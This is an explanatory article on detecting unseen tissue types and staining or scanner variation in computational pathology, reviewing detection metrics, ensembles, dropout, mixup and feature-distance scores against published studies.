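# Detecting unseen tissue types and staining variation in computational pathology

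## What differs between tissue slides, and which differences should raise an alarm?

Computational pathology uses software to analyse digitised images of tissue, mostly to help pathologists find, classify and grade disease. The software works on whole-slide images, which are high-magnification scans of glass microscope slides and often contain billions of pixels. In *Computational Pathology*, a survey of more than 700 papers, Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2023) date the turning point for digital slides to April 2017, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a Philips scanner for diagnostic use.

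Many programs in this field are classifiers, which developers train on slides with known diagnoses and which then assign one of those diagnoses to each new slide. Hospitals also receive kinds of tissue that the developers never collected. Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, note that many breast cancer datasets leave out borderline lesions and the rarer carcinoma subtypes because examples are scarce or hard to label. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data so that a pathologist can read them instead. A slide may be unlike the training data because the disease is new to the model, or because a different laboratory prepared an ordinary case.

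### From biopsy to pixels

A clinician removes the tissue with a needle or by surgery, and the laboratory fixes it in formalin to preserve its structure. Staff embed the tissue in paraffin wax, shave thin slices from the block with a microtome, stain the slices, cover them with glass and scan them. Fixation affects the final image because it changes how strongly the tissue takes up dye. When surgeons need an answer during an operation, the laboratory freezes the tissue instead, which can crack the block and leave its own artefacts.

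Laboratories choose their own slice thickness, usually between 2 and 5 micrometres. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of that choice in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*. One technician cut 16 specimens of normal thyroid at eight thicknesses, from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, and the team stained all the slides in a single batch and scanned them on one machine. Thicker slices were darker and blurrier, with less distinct nuclei. Even within the routine range, nuclei in the same specimens differed significantly in brightness between 2 and 3 micrometres and between 3 and 5.

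Cutting can also contaminate a slide. Slices pass through a water bath, and a fragment of another patient's tissue left in the bath may end up on the glass. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites counts of such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of one square millimetre.

Slides also differ in their stain. Haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine pair of dyes, colour cell nuclei dark purple and the cytoplasm light pink, according to *Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The shades depend on the chemicals, the protocol and the thickness of the slice, and software can even out only part of the variation. Immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to colour a chosen protein, produces a different set of colours.

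The scanner picks focus points across the slide, captures the tissue in tiles or strips and stitches them into one image. A badly chosen focus point blurs a region, and a misaligned strip leaves a seam. At a nominal magnification of 40×, each pixel is 0.25 micrometres wide, so a square centimetre of tissue becomes an image of 1.6 billion pixels, or 4.8 gigabytes uncompressed. Sensors, light sources and calibration differ between scanners. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, digitised the same 51 prostate slides on three scanners and found that the image patches grouped by scanner. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* describes three scanners that differed in colour, optical density and noise, but adds that such differences generally do not disturb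 a pathologist.

### Why a classifier cannot answer "neither"

An image of 1.6 billion pixels is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called patches, each of which is a separate input. A square centimetre at 20×, half the magnification above, gives about 1,500 patches of 512 by 512 pixels. A pretrained network then turns each patch into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch. Irmakci and colleagues' prostate cancer model uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, use one network that gives 512 numbers per patch and another that gives 768 for a whole slide. The individual numbers have no labels such as "gland" or "purple". Similar patches get similar vectors, and the similarity can come from the shape of the cells,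 the colour of the dye or both. Another component often takes a weighted average of the patch vectors to produce one vector for the slide, which the classifier uses.

Kahya and colleagues chose the task of classifying lung cancer as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The last layer of a classifier for this task computes one number per label, say 4 and 1. The softmax function raises *e* to each number and divides by the total, so the first label gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95, and the second gets 0.05. The two always add up to 1. If a slide shows small-cell carcinoma, a different lung cancer that was missing from the training data, the classifier has no third output for "neither" and may again give one label 0.95. A high score doesn't guarantee that the label fits, because softmax only compares the available labels with one another.

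### Unseen tissue and acquisition shift

Unseen tissue is a tissue or disease type absent from the training data, so none of the model's labels is correct for it. Machine-learning papers call this semantic shift. Acquisition shift, which the papers call covariate shift, is a change of laboratory, stain, scanner or processing that alters the image but not its correct label, which is still one the model has. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on everyday photographs, gives the example of a blurry picture of a dog, which should still count as a dog.

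Oh and colleagues point out that unseen tissue, like staining variation, generally changes the image. Detection is hard because a detector uses only the image, and both kinds of change move the feature vector.

Whether a slide counts as unseen tissue also depends on the list of labels, and some common cases are hard to classify, such as bowel in a prostate biopsy. Urologists long took these biopsies through the wall of the rectum, and the needle often picked up a piece of it. *Non-prostatic pathology on prostate needle-biopsy* (van den Bergh, Wolters and colleagues, 2009) reports colorectal tissue in 15% of prostate needle biopsies. Linmans and colleagues used such biopsies to test detectors of unfamiliar tissue. Oh and colleagues object that bowel beside the prostate does not necessarily change the prostate diagnosis, so they consider the case closer to acquisition shift. They accept that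 an alarm makes sense if the stray tissue misleads the model or alters the patient's treatment or outlook.

Stray tissue can mislead the model and, at least sometimes, matters clinically. Van den Bergh and colleagues cite rectal abnormalities in 17% of the bowel tissue picked up in prostate needle biopsies, or about 2.5% of all such biopsies. They also describe a 71-year-old man whose biopsy revealed a carcinoid, a tumour of hormone-producing cells, in the rectal lining. Irmakci and colleagues tested the effect on models by adding patches from other organs to prostate slides. Patches from a low-grade bladder tumour caused many false reports of prostate cancer, while patches from a colon polyp caused fewer. The argument over bowel tissue is easier to settle once we specify what the model is labelling. If its labels cover only prostate tissue, none is correct for a single patch of bowel, but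 there is still a correct label for the biopsy as a whole.

Cancers that look alike in different organs raise a similar problem. Adenocarcinoma, a cancer that forms gland-like structures, arises in the lung, breast, colon and pancreas, and Kahya and colleagues describe its appearance as almost identical across those sites. A colon adenocarcinoma is unseen tissue for their two-label lung model, because "lung adenocarcinoma" would be wrong. A model that only separates tumour from healthy tissue has a correct label for the same slide. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes a histology model that sorts tiny image crops into dividing cells, look-alikes and neither. TheMIBOOD team counts other tumour types, some of them from dogs, as unfamiliar, although the model's labels still apply to dividing cells in those tumours. They do so because the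 context differs enough that unreliable answers can reasonably be expected. That is a prediction about accuracy, which is a separate question from whether the labels fit.

Pen marks, air bubbles and blur don't change a slide's correct label as long as enough tissue remains visible. Paige Prostate, a commercial program that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, flags a slide when its 224-by-224-pixel thumbnail differs significantly from those of the slides used in development. Common triggers are missing prostate tissue, cracks or bubbles, and marker strokes, according to *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*. If 224 pixels span a centimetre, each covers about 45 micrometres, which is wider than most cells, so the check can catch a spoiled or misfiled slide but is poorly suited to detecting a rare tumour.

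Blur is more awkward because mild blur looks harmless. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues took patches that a prostate cancer model had classified correctly and progressively blurred them. At a level of blur that pathologists still found tolerable, the model missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches, about 5%. So a model can misclassify a slide even when the disease is familiar and the image looks acceptable to an expert.

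### Near and far

Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs from "near" to "far" by how closely they resemble the training data, and expect near inputs to be harder to detect. Among colorectal tissue types, Oh and colleagues expect muscle to be hard to tell from the connective tissue around a tumour, since both are fibrous, and fat to be easy. For their lung model, Kahya and colleagues add a "very near" grade. They class brain, skin and uterine cancers as far, adenocarcinomas of other organs as near, and other lung diseases, including rare lung cancers, as very near.

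IHC slides are at the opposite end of that scale, under "very far". They expose a gap in the definitions. An IHC slide of a lung adenocarcinoma still shows a lung adenocarcinoma, so it is strictly an acquisition shift. But it should raise an alarm, because a model trained on H&E shouldn't be expected to work on it.

The grades "near" and "far" are expectations about how hard cases will be to detect, and results do not always match them. With whole-slide feature vectors, the detector of Kahya and colleagues separated the supposedly near colon cancers from lung cancer more cleanly than it separated the supposedly far uterine cancers. With patch vectors, it separated the uterine cancers more cleanly than two of the three collections of colon cancer slides. For their largest set of photographs, which has 1,000 categories, Zhang and colleagues do not use similarity of meaning and instead call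 a dataset near if existing detectors do badly on it. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a detector works on "near" cases unless they know who chose the cases and how.

### Should every shifted slide raise an alarm?

Researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag acquisition shift. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to tell shifted images from familiar ones. They argue that medical training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy, so a model that works everywhere may be hard to achieve, and recognising a shifted image can then be more useful than trying to make the model more robust. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes similar reasoning in earlier work, which held that systems should identify and reject covariate-shifted inputs because the shift usually reduces a model's accuracy substantially.

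Oh and colleagues would flag only the shifted slides that the model gets wrong. They argue that flagging every shifted slide conflicts with generalisation, a model's ability to work on data from elsewhere. Suppose a hospital buys a model trained in another city, and the model reads 90 of every 100 local slides correctly. A detector that flags every shifted slide would stop all 100, so the hospital could not use the model. This standard also works against better models, because developers who train a network to ignore stain colour remove the signal in its feature vectors that a detector would use to recognise a new stain. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) makes the same point about machine learning in general, where the primary goal is to generalise beyond the training distribution.

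How much material a hospital would discard depends on the model. When Oh and colleagues applied simulated blur, colour changes and other faults to colorectal patches, one network still scored 90%, while another scored 53%.

Flagging only the errors is difficult because nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong, whereas checking for a changed scanner doesn't require knowing this. In the prostate stress test, one set of images was unusually sensitive to added brightness and contrast, and Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues traced this to an operator who had calibrated the scanner by eye. Any hospital would want to know that, but through a single message to whoever maintains the scanner rather than a refusal on every slide. Gutbrod and colleagues' argument is a good one for monitoring laboratories, but Oh and colleagues' is better for an alarm on individual slides, since there is no benefit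 in withholding a correct reading. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that more recent work on photographs has moved towards sorting shifted images case by case, though each study sorts them by its own definition.

### Four cases to keep apart

Crossing the two kinds of change gives four cases. "Laboratory" here stands for the whole chain from fixation to scanner.

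| | Known laboratory | New laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Known tissue | No alarm | No alarm |
| Unseen tissue | Alarm | Alarm |

A good detector flags unseen tissue in both columns and does not flag known tissue in either. The upper right cell applies only if the model's output is still correct. If a new stain or a blurred scan causes errors, a warning is useful, but predicting errors on known tissue is a separate task that needs its own test.

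Experiments that fill only the upper left and lower right cells can mislead. If the known tissue comes from one hospital and the new disease from another, a detector that responds only to the scanner gets a perfect score. Yang and colleagues partly avoid this problem in a chest X-ray benchmark by filling three cells. They train on X-rays from the Valencia region, add COVID-19 cases from other sources as known disease from a new place, and use bone X-rays and CT scans from further collections as unfamiliar images. The benchmark still lacks an unseen condition from the original source. Researchers can supply one with a held-out class test, in which they remove a tissue or tumour type from the training data and then present it to the detector, prepared and scanned exactly like the rest.

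Evidence from photographs suggests that the upper right cell will cause trouble. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven detectors and found that none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting a large share of shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Scoring a detector on ten slides

Two measures are the most common in the literature, and ten invented slides can illustrate both. Suppose a detector gives each slide a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unfamiliar. Five slides of known tissue score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five of unseen tissue score 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

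AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar slide scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The unfamiliar slide scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. In the other two pairs, unfamiliar slides scoring 0.50 and 0.60 fall below a familiar slide scoring 0.70. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. Because AUROC doesn't require an alarm threshold, it is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show a hospital where to set one.

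FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, does fix a threshold. It usually means the share of unfamiliar inputs let through when the threshold keeps 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. With five familiar slides, keeping four would be only 80%, so all five have to pass and the threshold sits just above 0.70. The unseen slides at 0.50 and 0.60 also pass, so the FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%.

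Studies differ, however, in which class they call positive. If the unseen slides are the positive class, the threshold has to catch 95% of them, which here means all five, so it drops to just below 0.50. FPR95 is then the share of familiar slides wrongly flagged. Only one familiar slide, at 0.70, scores above the threshold, so the same detector on the same slides has an FPR95 of 20%. The earlier figure of 40% was the share of unseen slides missed. AUROC is 92% under both conventions.

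Yang and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95% of familiar inputs, as do Kahya and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues call unfamiliar inputs positive, so their FPR95, read literally, measures false alarms. Gutbrod and colleagues also call unfamiliar inputs positive, but they set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar data pass. This would fix the false alarm rate at 5%, so their FPR95 makes sense only as the share of unfamiliar inputs let through.

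The choice of familiar slides matters at least as much. Five more slides of known tissue, from a new laboratory, might score 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.92. The same unseen slides score higher than these in only 15 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 60%. Zhang and colleagues' standard test leaves such inputs out, while their "full-spectrum" test, which follows Yang and colleagues, adds them to the familiar group. Pooling all ten familiar slides gives an AUROC of 76%, which hides a good result in one laboratory and a result not far from guessing in the other.

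## Do ensembles notice a tumour type they were never shown?

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same slides, usually from different random starting weights. Its output for a new patch is the average of their predictions. Training fits every network to the same slides but doesn't determine what each will predict for a tumour type missing from them. The networks may therefore disagree about such a tumour, and their disagreement could be used to flag it. Most tests of this idea date from 2020 to 2023 and use lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. In those tests, ensembles usually did a little better than a single network, but not well enough to rely on.

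### Confidence, entropy and disagreement

An ensemble has M networks, each of which gives a patch a probability for every label. Network m gives label c the probability pₘ(c), and p̄(c) is the average of this probability over all M networks. Researchers commonly compute three scores from these probabilities.

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the averaged probabilities, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar patch:

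confidence = max p̄(c)

A single network has this score too, which makes it the usual baseline. Entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c)

With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual members:

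MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The remainder measures how much the members disagree, and it is zero only when they all give the same probabilities. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) call the first term total uncertainty, the subtracted term data uncertainty and the remainder model uncertainty. In theory, model uncertainty is the best of the three for detecting unseen tissue, because every member can give fifty-fifty probabilities for a patch on the edge of an ordinary tumour, which makes the other two high even though the tissue is not new.

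Three invented patches show how the scores behave for five networks with the labels "tumour" and "normal".

| Patch | Probability of tumour from each network | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a familiar tumour | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unknown tumour, members disagree | 0.99, 0.95, 0.50, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
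| Unknown tumour, members agree | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.005 |

Of the three scores, only mutual information distinguishes the ambiguous edge from the tumour on which the members disagree. When the members agree on an unknown tumour, all three scores indicate a routine case. A familiar adenocarcinoma could produce the same five probabilities, and then no formula applied to them could tell the two tumours apart. Adding networks won't help if they have all learned the same rule, for example that crowded, dark nuclei mean tumour. Oh and colleagues warn that entropy and mutual information can both be falsely low for inputs far from the training data.

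### Dropout, heads and blended images

A five-network ensemble takes roughly five times the computing of one network, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get varied predictions.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. In the Monte Carlo version, they leave it on, run the same patch through the network many times and treat the outputs as if they came from different ensemble members. In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) ran each patch 50 times and applied dropout at a single point, just before the last layer, so all 50 runs shared the same features and differed only in how the last layer combined them.

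A multi-head network has one shared body and several output branches, called heads, that each make a prediction. One run through the network produces all the predictions, and the whole model trains at once. However, the heads can all learn the same thing. Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) address this in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* with a "meta-loss", a rule that distributes the training signal among the heads so that they specialise.

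Mixup changes the training images instead. It blends two random patches, A and B, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

new image = λ × image A + (1 − λ) × image B

new label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with a weight λ setting the share of each. If a blend is 70% tumour image and 30% normal image, the network learns to call it 70% tumour. The software draws a new λ at random each time. The aim is for a network trained on intermediate labels to also give intermediate answers for images that fit neither label well. At test time, mixup uses one network and its ordinary maximum softmax probability.

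### Squamous cancer in a lymph node

Thagaard and colleagues compared a five-network ensemble, dropout and mixup for finding breast adenocarcinoma that has spread to lymph nodes. They developed their models on 372 H&E slides from six hospitals, cut into patches of 512 by 512 pixels. For the novelty test, the familiar group was 135 breast cancer slides from Hospital B, which had supplied no training data. The unfamiliar group was the tumour regions in 20 slides of head and neck squamous cell carcinoma from Hospital C. This cancer arises from the flat cells that line surfaces such as the mouth and throat, and the training slides contained none of it.

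The team also ran the test on only five slides of well-differentiated squamous carcinoma. Cells in these tumours still resemble normal squamous cells, so they look least like adenocarcinoma. The last column below gives the AUROC on the squamous cancer slides for the models' original task, telling tumour from normal tissue. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Novelty AUROC, all squamous | FPR95 | Novelty AUROC, well-differentiated | FPR95 | Tumour or normal, AUROC |
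|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64.1 | 97.6 | 70.6 | 90.9 | 95.4 |
| Ensemble of five | 73.2 | 92.6 | 81.6 | 71.1 | 96.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 59.8 | 99.3 | 67.5 | 84.8 | 95.9 |
| Mixup | 86.3 | 47.5 | 86.5 | 44.6 | 95.8 |

The ensemble beat the single network by nine points of AUROC but was still of little practical use. Thagaard and colleagues don't specify which class is positive for FPR95, but the ensemble's 92.6% would be too high for hospital use either way. Dropout did worse than the single network, which they attribute to dropout being too weak an ensemble.

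Mixup was clearly the best at detecting unseen tumour types, but weaker on other measures. On breast cancer slides from hospitals that had contributed training data, it was 86.5% accurate, compared with 90.1% for the ensemble. On lymph nodes containing colon cancer, its uncertainty was also the worst at predicting its mistakes, with an AUROC of 71.5% compared with the ensemble's 78.6%.

The test's design leaves some doubt about what the novelty scores measured. The familiar patches came from Hospital B and the squamous patches from Hospital C, so both the tissue and the laboratory differed. The familiar group also included normal tissue, while the unfamiliar group was all tumour. A score that was simply higher for tumour than for normal tissue would have partly separated the groups without detecting novelty. The researchers could have checked both effects using the 40 slides of normal lymph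 node from Hospital C in their squamous collection. If these had also scored as unfamiliar, the hospital would have explained part of the result. These methods may therefore be worse at recognising a new tumour than the table suggests.

### Was the missed alarm an error?

The ensemble distinguished squamous tumour from normal tissue with an AUROC of 96.3%, close to the 98.1% it reached on the breast slides from Hospital B. It did not flag the squamous tumour as a new type, and whether it should have depends on the labels. The label "tumour" is correct for squamous carcinoma, and a pathologist who examines the marked area will see what kind it is. But "metastatic breast adenocarcinoma" would be wrong and could lead doctors to overlook a second cancer that started somewhere else.

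The same models did worse on a tumour whose label was right. Thagaard and colleagues also tested them on lymph nodes containing adenocarcinoma from the colon, again from Hospital C. The ensemble classified 78.1% of those patches correctly, compared with 89.7% on the squamous slides and 94.3% on the breast slides from Hospital B. Its confidence did not fall as far as its accuracy, so the average gap between the two rose from 0.6 percentage points on the breast slides to 7.5 on the colon slides. Whether a tumour was new to the ensemble was therefore a poor guide to how often the ensemble got it wrong, and a hospital that wants to prevent mistakes would have gained more from a warning about the colon slides than from one about the squamous slides.

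The team concluded that the software was ready for clinical use within the organ and disease it was trained for, provided that users did not expect it to flag new abnormalities. That caveat, at least, seems right. A laboratory that receives lymph nodes from patients with many kinds of cancer would need another way to keep unsuitable slides away from the model.

### Lymphoma and stray bowel

Lymphoma, a cancer of the immune cells that fill a lymph node, is a more serious test because a model could mislabel it as "normal". Linmans and colleagues trained models to separate normal lymph node from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on nodes containing lymphoma. The best ten-head network reached an AUROC of 91.7%. An ensemble of ten separate networks reached 86.8%, which is 2.6 points higher than a plain single network (84.2%, according to the slides of their conference talk, *Efficient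 Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology*).

The intervals in the talk are wide, running from 86.3% to 96.5% for the multi-head network, 79.9% to 92.9% for the ensemble and 77.5% to 91.3% for the single network. Their overlap makes the ranking uncertain, though it doesn't rule out a real difference, since all the methods faced the same task. FPR95 was 45.2% for the single network, 43.4% for the ensemble and 28.9% for the multi-head network, whose interval ran from 12.0% to 46.2%. The positive class isn't specified in the talk.

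The published versions also report different results for dropout. The proceedings and the talk give it an AUROC of 88.3%, which would put it ahead of the ensemble, while an abstract by Linmans and colleagues on the conference website gives 86.5%, just behind. According to that abstract, the meta-loss raised AUROC from 87.4% to 88.7%, a small gain compared with the width of the intervals. A later thesis from the University of British Columbia, *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection*, applied the multi-head design to models trained only on slide labels and also reports better detection with a meta-loss.

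Linmans, Elfwing, van der Laak and Litjens published a broader comparison of methods in 2023. According to Oh and colleagues, it used two cases, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma in lymph nodes and prostate biopsies that contained pieces of bowel. Oh and colleagues dispute that the bowel is unseen tissue. They also consider it too easy to detect, because prostate, colon and lymph node look very different. A detector that finds bowel in a prostate biopsy may still miss a rare prostate tumour.

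The objection that the task is easy is weaker for lymphoma, which consists of the same general kind of cell as the node around it. In the 2020 test the ensemble still made many mistakes, with an AUROC of 86.8%. The labels are more open to criticism, because if the second label means "no breast metastasis" rather than "normal", it is true of a node full of lymphoma. An alarm is still justified under either wording, because a pathologist who trusted the label would miss a cancer.

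### From uncertain patches to an uncertain slide

These methods score patches, but a pathologist needs to know which slides to open. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022) report in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* that the 2023 study built slide-level predictions for prostate cancer from the uncertainties of individual patches. How the software pools the patches can decide whether a small piece of foreign tissue is detected.

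A hypothetical biopsy slide has 1,500 patches, 15 of which show stray bowel. The bowel patches have an entropy of 0.90 bits and the rest 0.10. The slide's average is 0.108, barely above the 0.100 of a slide without bowel. Averaging only the 1% of patches with the highest entropy separates the two slides clearly, giving 0.90 for the one with bowel and 0.10 for the one without.

On real slides, familiar tissue also contains uncertain patches. Mehrtens and colleagues found that many of the patches with the least certain predictions lay along tumour borders, where healthy and cancerous tissue meet. An ordinary cancer slide with 15 such patches at 0.90 bits would get the same score as the slide with stray bowel. A detector that pools the most uncertain patches is therefore equally sensitive to small areas of new tissue and small areas of ordinary ambiguity.

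Mehrtens and colleagues used patch pooling to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of colorectal cancer. Averaging the most confident 1% of patch predictions gave a slide-level AUROC of 62.4%, while a model that learned how much weight to give each patch reached 71.7%. Their test concerned diagnosis rather than novelty detection, but it suggests that simple pooling rules can lose a lot of information.

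### What an ensemble adds in another hospital

When only the hospital changes, the tissue is familiar, so a useful uncertainty score should rise only where the model makes mistakes. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained five networks on slides from two Dutch centres to find breast cancer metastases, then tested them on 114 slides from a Swedish centre. They also tried test-time augmentation, which runs one network many times on slightly altered copies of a patch, such as rotated or recoloured ones.

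The classifier transferred well, with its AUROC falling only from 97.5% to 96.8%. The team then measured how well each uncertainty score separated wrong predictions from right ones. The figures below are AUROCs in per cent, for a model that classifies a patch as tumour when the predicted tumour probability exceeds 0.5.

| Score | Dutch slides | Swedish slides |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, single network | 79.8 | 77.9 |
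| Ensemble, entropy | 81.8 | 76.6 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 82.8 | 76.9 |
| Ensemble, "sample mean uncertainty" | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 62.6 | 58.8 |

The ensemble scored two or three points higher than plain softmax on the Dutch slides. On the Swedish slides, entropy and mutual information did slightly worse than softmax, and only the team's own score, sample mean uncertainty, still did better.

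That last result is odd because sample mean uncertainty and the entropy of the average should have the same AUROC. Sample mean uncertainty is 1 − 2(s̄ − 0.5)², where s̄ is the average probability of tumour. With two labels, both scores rise steadily as s̄ approaches one half, so they rank patches in the same order. Their AUROCs match on the Dutch slides, at 81.8%, but not on the Swedish ones. The difference must come from something other than the two formulas as printed, such as a detail of the computation. It is therefore not evidence that the new score works better on slides from a new hospital, and it leaves unclear whether the ensemble's AUROC there was a point higher or lower than softmax's.

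The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that uncertainty estimates detect 70% to 90% of the model's mistakes. Those figures seem to be the range of the AUROCs, which are not detection rates. How many mistakes a hospital would catch depends on the uncertainty threshold and on how many correct predictions it is willing to recheck.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also compared two types of breast cancer in the Swedish slides. Ductal carcinoma makes up about 70% of breast cancers. Lobular carcinoma makes up about 10% and infiltrates tissue in less obvious patterns, so the team used it to stand in for any subtype that is scarce in training data. The correct label for both is "tumour". The model's accuracy was 93.9% on the ductal set and 82.3% on the lobular set, although both used the same healthy patches. It therefore made mistakes about three times as often on the lobular set. The ensemble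 was also worse at detecting mistakes there, with an AUROC of 67.8% compared with 84.2% on the ductal set, barely ahead of plain softmax at 66.3%.

Mehrtens and colleagues examined how much the result depends on the kind of change. They used 50 slides from five Dutch clinics and divided the clinics in two ways. In the weaker shift, the new clinics had a scanner already represented in training. In the stronger shift, their scanners were also new. They discarded the least certain patches step by step, measured accuracy on the rest and took the area under the resulting curve, where 1 would be perfect.

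Under the weaker shift, a single network scored 0.938 on the new clinics and a five-network ensemble scored 0.935. Under the stronger shift, the ensemble scored higher, at 0.964 against 0.940. This measure depends on accuracy as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so part of the gain may reflect better predictions. No method came first in every setting, though ensembles were the most consistent. Most of the benefit came from setting aside the least certain 20% of patches.

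In some settings, the models were also more accurate on slides from new clinics than on new slides from the clinics they had trained on, and the results varied considerably with the choice of clinics. With only 50 slides in total, a few unusual ones can affect the results more than the choice between two methods does. Together with the Swedish results, the study supports using an ensemble for slightly better and steadier predictions, but not as protection against errors on slides from a new laboratory.

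### Ensembles of foundation models

Since 2025, researchers have built ensembles from pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on many slides that others reuse to extract feature vectors. Models with different designs and training data might be less likely to fail on the same inputs than five copies of one network.

PICTURE combines several foundation models to tell glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lymphoma of the central nervous system, which can look very similar. *Uncertainty-aware ensemble of foundation models differentiates glioblastoma from its mimics* (2025) describes its development with 2,141 slides from around the world. Harvard Medical School's *AI distinguishes glioblastoma look alike cancers during surgery* reports near-perfect accuracy in separating the two. Both diseases were among PICTURE's labels, so this accuracy doesn't measure how it handles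 an unseen tumour type. To detect unfamiliar inputs, PICTURE uses a separate component instead of relying on disagreement between the ensemble's members. This component, a normalizing flow, estimates how probable an input is given the training data.

Tchokponhoue and colleagues combined five foundation models in a system named DICE and tested it on prostate and breast cancer slides. They kept these models fixed and trained a small classifier on top of each. In one test, they trained on the Camelyon16 collection of lymph node slides, tested on Camelyon17 and checked whether entropy was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. The best version of DICE reached a Cliff's delta of 0.66, which corresponds to an AUROC of 83%, and beat both dropout and an ordinary ensemble built on one foundation model. The study didn't include an unseen tumour type, and the shift in this test was modest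 because the two Dutch hospitals behind Camelyon16 are among the five behind Camelyon17.

DICE's training could also make it less likely to notice new tissue, because it penalises each classifier for differing from the other four. Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that, with five members, the mutual information for a slide can be no more than 0.16 times the total penalty on that slide. They treat lower disagreement as a benefit because it means less model uncertainty. But training the members to agree on familiar slides may also make them agree on a tumour none of them has seen, as in the last row of the invented example. They acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates, but only a held-out class test could show whether DICE's members agree on unseen tumours in this way.

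The probabilities may also leave out information needed to detect an unseen tumour type. Two tumours can produce the same five probabilities but have quite different feature vectors, because a classifier with two labels reduces hundreds of numbers to one. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022) found that a method sensitive to distance from the training data did better than dropout and ensembles. In tests by Oh and colleagues, a pair of single-network scores, one of which uses feature vectors, matched or beat an ensemble of four.

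## Do feature-distance scores find held-out tissue better than ensembles?

Feature-distance scores often find held-out tissue better than ensembles, though the result depends on the score and on the network that supplies the feature vectors. These scores measure how far a patch's feature vector lies from those of the training data, so they can use information that the classifier's probabilities leave out. Oh and colleagues compared three such scores with an ensemble of four networks in 28 settings. ViM, which combines feature vectors with the classifier's outputs, detected held-out tissue better than the ensemble's entropy in 23 settings. The Mahalanobis score did so in 18 and a nearest-neighbour score in 13.

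### The Mahalanobis score, step by step

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed this score for neural networks and tested it on photographs. The score treats each known class as a cloud of points in feature space and assumes the clouds all have the same shape.

The calculation starts with the mean feature vector of each class. If f(x) is the feature vector of patch x, and N(c) training patches have the label c, then

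μ(c) = (1/N(c)) Σ f(x), summed over the patches with label c

The next step is the shared covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which features vary together. With N training patches in total,

S = (1/N) Σ (f(x) − μ(c)) (f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ, summed over all patches, each with its own class mean

For a new patch, the software computes the distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

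d(x) = min over c of √[(f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(c))]

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ corrects for ordinary variation, so a shift counts for less in directions where familiar patches already vary widely. When the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. Lee and colleagues use the squared distance with a minus sign, which ranks patches in the same order.

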